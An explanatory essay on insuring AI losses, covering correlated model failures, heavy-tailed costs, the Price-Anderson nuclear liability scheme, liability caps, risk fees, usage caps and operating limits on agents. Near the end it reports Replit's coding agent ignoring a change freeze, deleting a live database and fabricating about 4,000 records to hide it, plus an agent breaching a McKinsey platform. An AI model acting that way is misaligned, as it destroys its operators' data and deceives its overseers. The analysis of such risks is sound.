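### One shared failure and one enormous loss

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of the enterprise market for general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of insured firms. Trout and colleagues say this concentration creates textbook conditions for heavy-tailed losses, which is a fair description of an insurer's total losses. But a shared cause and a heavy tail are different problems, and either alone can make pooling fail.

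Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of an incident in a year.

| Cause and cost of incidents | Expected total | Chance that the total exceeds 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes, 1 million each | 10 million | almost 0 |
| One shared cause, 1 million each | 10 million | 1% |
| Separate causes, Pareto(0.5) costs in millions | infinite | over 63% |

If clients' losses have separate causes and fixed costs, insurance works as usual. If the losses share one cause, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1 billion in the other. No client's loss has a heavy tail, and the expected total is the same as before, but adding another 1,000 clients who use the same model only raises the payout in the bad year to 2 billion. If costs follow a Pareto(0.5) distribution, pooling fails even if the losses have separate causes, because a single loss can exceed all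 the premiums.

The second and third portfolios also need different remedies. A policy limit of 1 million would turn the third portfolio into the first but would not help with the second. Excluding failures of the underlying model would protect the insurer in the second case but not in the third. With either measure, the clients bear the losses that the insurer no longer covers.

An insurer can limit its losses from a shared flaw by covering clients that use different models. If the 1,000 clients were divided equally among four models with unrelated flaws, the insurer would have about a 4% chance of a bad year, but in such a year it would nearly always pay 250 million instead of 1 billion. Because three suppliers dominate the market, an insurer can't spread its clients much more widely than that. Some weaknesses also affect models from several suppliers. Trout and colleagues list prompts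 that defeat the safeguards of many models and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

A shared change can be deliberate. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup model from another supplier. This helps in an outage, which everyone can see, but is less useful when the first model keeps working and gives bad advice, because the harm comes before anyone thinks of switching.

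A shared cause can also operate within one firm. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. The insurer's bill then depends on whether the claims count as one loss or many under the contract. With 5,000 claims of $20,000 each and a limit of $1 million per loss, the insurer owes $1 million if they count as one loss and $100 million if they count separately, unless an annual limit caps the total. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on a similar question, as insurers disputed whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

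Exclusions for failures of the underlying model are hard to apply because someone has to establish whether the model made the mistake or the client configured it badly. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without detailed logs.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear loss

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when utilities would not build reactors without some limit on their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how it now divides the cost of an accident to the public:

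| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | about $0.75 billion |
| Everything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | not specified |

Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take over six years to arrive. Pooling makes each owner far more likely to pay something, because an accident at any reactor can trigger a bill, but the bill for one accident never exceeds $166 million per reactor. Because the industry pools only a bounded part of the loss, it avoids the worst of the penalty for pooling infinite-mean losses.

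In return, reactor owners take on all liability for damage to the public, including damage that a supplier might otherwise have to pay for, and they waive most legal defences after a severe release. Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, just as some now exclude AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives Price-Anderson cover as the reason for the nuclear exclusion, but no comparable scheme covers what the AI exclusions leave out.

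Payments above the cap need the approval of Congress, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The government's backing is therefore weaker than Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe it as the third layer. Victims bear the losses above the cap until Congress acts, and taxpayers might cover them afterwards.

That remainder could be large. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion. Published estimates of α for nuclear accidents range from 0.6 to 0.7. If accident costs started at $1 million, had an α of 0.65 and could not exceed $1 trillion, more than three quarters of the expected cost would lie above the cap of $16.3 billion.

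No accident has yet led to claims large enough to reach the upper layers. The largest set of claims, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. As its supporters say, the act has so far given victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. But with a tail this heavy, decades without a large payment are to be expected even if the cover is badly underpriced.

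### Copying the nuclear cap for AI

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a conflict over who will pay. US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier to sue developers.

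*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues for following the nuclear model. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

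Trout argues that limited liability already acts as a cap, in response to the objection that capping liability would make developers careless. If a developer has $20 billion, a $100 billion cap with compulsory insurance up to that amount would let victims collect up to five times as much. Compulsory insurance also makes developers pay a definite premium now instead of facing a vague cost later. Trout thinks this matters because the most successful developers are probably those who most underestimate the risks.

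Insurers might also make the technology safer. They would have too little data to price such rare events from past claims, so they would have to study how accidents happen and inspect their clients. Nuclear insurers employ specialized engineers and carry out regular inspections. AI insurers would probably also have to pool their capital, which would leave them little reason to withhold safety research from one another.

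Trout's argument about the height of the cap is weaker. It holds that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Suppose accident costs start at $1 million and cannot exceed $100 trillion. With a cap of $200 billion, a developer and its insurers would bear about 68% of the expected cost if α is 1, but 4.5% if α is 0.5. A developer that pays 4.5% of the expected cost of its activity has an incentive to do too much, even if it is as careful as it can be. Trout accepts this weaker check on activity partly because frontier AI may bring large benefits to others, so if α is 0.5, the argument depends on those benefits being large enough to offset the 95.5% of expected cost that the developer and its insurers don't bear.

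Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. One alternative is a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, because its members' money would be at stake. The nuclear industry has a mutual of this kind, and Trout and colleagues credit it and a related inspection body with a sharp fall in serious incidents.

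An AI mutual would be a weaker source of money than the nuclear pool. Five developers would have to commit $3 billion each to match what the pool can draw from 95 reactors. Their losses might also have a common cause, such as an attack that works on all their models, and every member would then need the money at once. The case for a mutual therefore depends more on how well it could prevent accidents than on how much it could pay for them.

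Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the same concern about state-backed compensation for AI. Companies could keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and governments might compete to offer the laxest rules. Trout and colleagues respond that governments are exposed anyway, since they cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, and that promising help in advance lets them demand fees and safety measures in return. They also report evidence that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged carelessness. To avoid this, a government has to charge for its promise, which requires setting a price for covering disasters that have never happened.

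### Charging for disasters that have never happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should charge AI developers for the risk of catastrophe. Courts cannot collect damages from a developer after a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys civilization. But a developer can still pay for a smaller accident, and that accident may show that its system also carried a risk of something far worse. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that risk. If one such accident in 1,000 would have turned into a trillion-dollar disaster, an extra $1 billion per accident would make developers face the full expected cost while they can still afford it. The proposal needs no cap or new agency, and it penalizes the developers whose systems cause accidents.

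Trout (2024) makes four objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Punitive damages have never worked this way, and the change might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reveal the risk of a large one may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection between the two inconsistently and without much of the available information. The signal would also be so noisy that developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

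Heavy tails make the estimation problem worse. Suppose a developer can pay $10 billion and accident costs are Pareto(1) in millions of dollars. The expected unpaid cost per accident is $4.6 million if no accident can exceed $1 trillion, and $9.2 million if the limit is $100 trillion. With Pareto(0.5), the figures are $1.8 billion and $19.8 billion. A jury would have to choose the Pareto parameter α and the limit, and its choice could change the award by a factor of several thousand.

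Trout proposes that the government charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a federal programme that covers uninsurable losses, and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. The government's nuclear fees were much cruder. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so the fee gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size.

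A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Trout proposes using Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to put a risk above one in 1,000, and 20% actually do, those 20% receive a bonus. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

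Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a high estimate raises their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining collusion. These measures deal with dishonesty, but they don't make the estimates accurate, because experts who all share a mistaken belief will still be paid for reporting it honestly.

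The fee would also depend heavily on which disasters the agency lists. A one in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage adds $100 million to the fee, while a one in 100,000 chance of $100 trillion adds $1 billion, and no survey can reliably distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million. The programme's price as insurance would therefore be almost arbitrary. It makes more sense as a tax on risk. A developer that halves its chance of causing every listed disaster halves its fee, whatever damage figures the agency has chosen, so the fee rewards reducing risk even if its size is wrong. For human extinction, the programme could offer only this incentive because, as Trout acknowledges, no government could pay compensation afterwards.

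Nuclear insurance is a more hopeful precedent. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data, and attribute this partly to inspections by engineers. This is good evidence that, for moderate accidents, technical knowledge can replace a long record of claims. It is weaker evidence about the worst accidents, because claims from a US nuclear accident have never exceeded the first $500 million.

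### Hard stops and overage bills

Many people already have a capped contract for AI, because a subscription with a usage limit works much like an insurance policy with a payment limit. Caio Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, analyses such subscriptions from the provider's side. A customer pays a fixed price for the month and then makes N requests, which cost the provider S₁, S₂ and so on up to S_N. If the plan has a cap of K, the customer costs the provider

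C = min(K, S₁ + … + S_N).

The contract determines what happens at the cap. Suppose the cap is $100, and a customer's AI agent gets stuck in a loop that would use $1,000 of computing if nothing stopped it.

| When usage reaches the cap | Provider's cost | Customer's extra bill |
|---|---|---|
| Service stops | $100 | $0 |
| Service continues on a model that costs a fifth as much | $280 | $0 |
| Service continues and the customer pays the provider's cost | $1,000 | $900 |

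Only the hard stop prevents the loss, because the last $900 of computing never happens, as when a search program abandons a long run. The customer loses the service until the cap resets, which is a real drawback if the agent was doing something useful. Overage billing lets the loss continue and charges it to the customer, with no upper limit. Gomes cites a subscriber to Anthropic's coding tool whose usage was billed to a metered account by mistake, running up roughly $1,800 in two days.

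Overage billing does not always protect the provider either. Gomes simulated 10,000 heavy users of a $20 cloud plan, with overage priced at 15% of the normal retail rate. Even when the provider's cost was only 25% of the retail rate, it lost $1.9 million a month because it lost money on every extra unit. The cheaper model in the second row has the same weakness, because if uncapped usage had an infinite mean, a fifth of the excess would have one too.

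Gomes's main cost models, the gamma and lognormal distributions, have finite means, and Gomes suggests a Pareto-type tail only for modelling catastrophes. The success of these subscriptions is therefore not evidence that insurers can handle infinite-mean losses. With a hard stop, it hardly matters whether the mean would otherwise be finite, because each customer's cost has a ceiling. When Gomes replaced identical users with a mixture of light and heavy ones, keeping the average cost about the same, the 99% Expected Shortfall of the total rose by only 2% to 4%. A shared cause would still be a problem, since an update that made every customer's agent use more computing could bring all the customers to their caps in the same week.

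Whoever sets a cap also loses information about the costs above it. In one of Gomes's tests, the cap cut off 20% of the costs, and a standard fit that ignored this underestimated the spread of the lognormal distribution by 24%. A fit that allowed for the cap was accurate to within 1%. A provider considering a higher cap should use the second method, because the first would underestimate the cost of raising it.

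### Operating limits on AI agents

A firm that deploys an AI agent can apply similar limits to everything the agent does. Some limits make accidents rarer, and others restrict how much damage an accident can do. Only the second kind can turn an infinite expected cost into a finite one, so a firm that doubts its estimate of the tail should want at least one limit on damage.

A spending cap limits only the damage an agent does by spending. An agent with a budget of $100 can delete a database worth millions. It can also commit the firm to pay later, as Air Canada's chatbot did when it invented a refund policy that a tribunal made the airline honour. The cap should cover promises as well as payments, and it should apply to the combined total for all of a firm's agents. If 10,000 agents each have a limit of $1,000 and the same faulty update reaches all of them, the firm can lose $10 million.

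Restricted permissions prevent losses more directly, because an agent that cannot write to a database cannot delete it. But the surrounding software has to enforce the restriction, not just the agent's instructions. Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent was told to freeze all changes, deleted a live database anyway, and then invented about 4,000 records to hide what it had done. Software restrictions can fail too. In another of their cases, an autonomous agent found a flaw in an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and gained read and write access to its database within two hours.

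Requiring a person to approve risky actions is a weaker restriction, because it prevents a loss only if the person notices the mistake. If the person gets hundreds of requests a day and approves nearly all of them, the requirement mainly changes who gets blamed.

Making an action reversible limits the damage to the time and money needed to undo it. If a firm copies its database every hour, it loses at most an hour's work to a deletion, plus the time needed to restore the copy. This works only if the agent has no access to the copies and someone notices the deletion before the firm discards them. Some actions, such as leaking medical records, cannot be undone, so the firm has to rely on permissions to prevent them.

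Reversing a payment may only shift the loss to someone else. If an agent orders $50,000 of equipment by mistake and the firm cancels the payment after the seller has shipped the goods, the seller has neither the money nor the goods until they are returned. Holding every large payment for a day before sending it would prevent the loss but would slow business.

An emergency stop has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Trout and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that would slow down AI agents across many organizations when something goes wrong. That could stop a shared flaw from spreading, but it would also interrupt every firm that depends on those agents, including firms the flaw had not reached. If these included hospitals or payment systems, the stop could cause large losses at many organizations at once. Firms can reduce those losses by keeping a backup for essential work, such as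 staff who still know how to do it.
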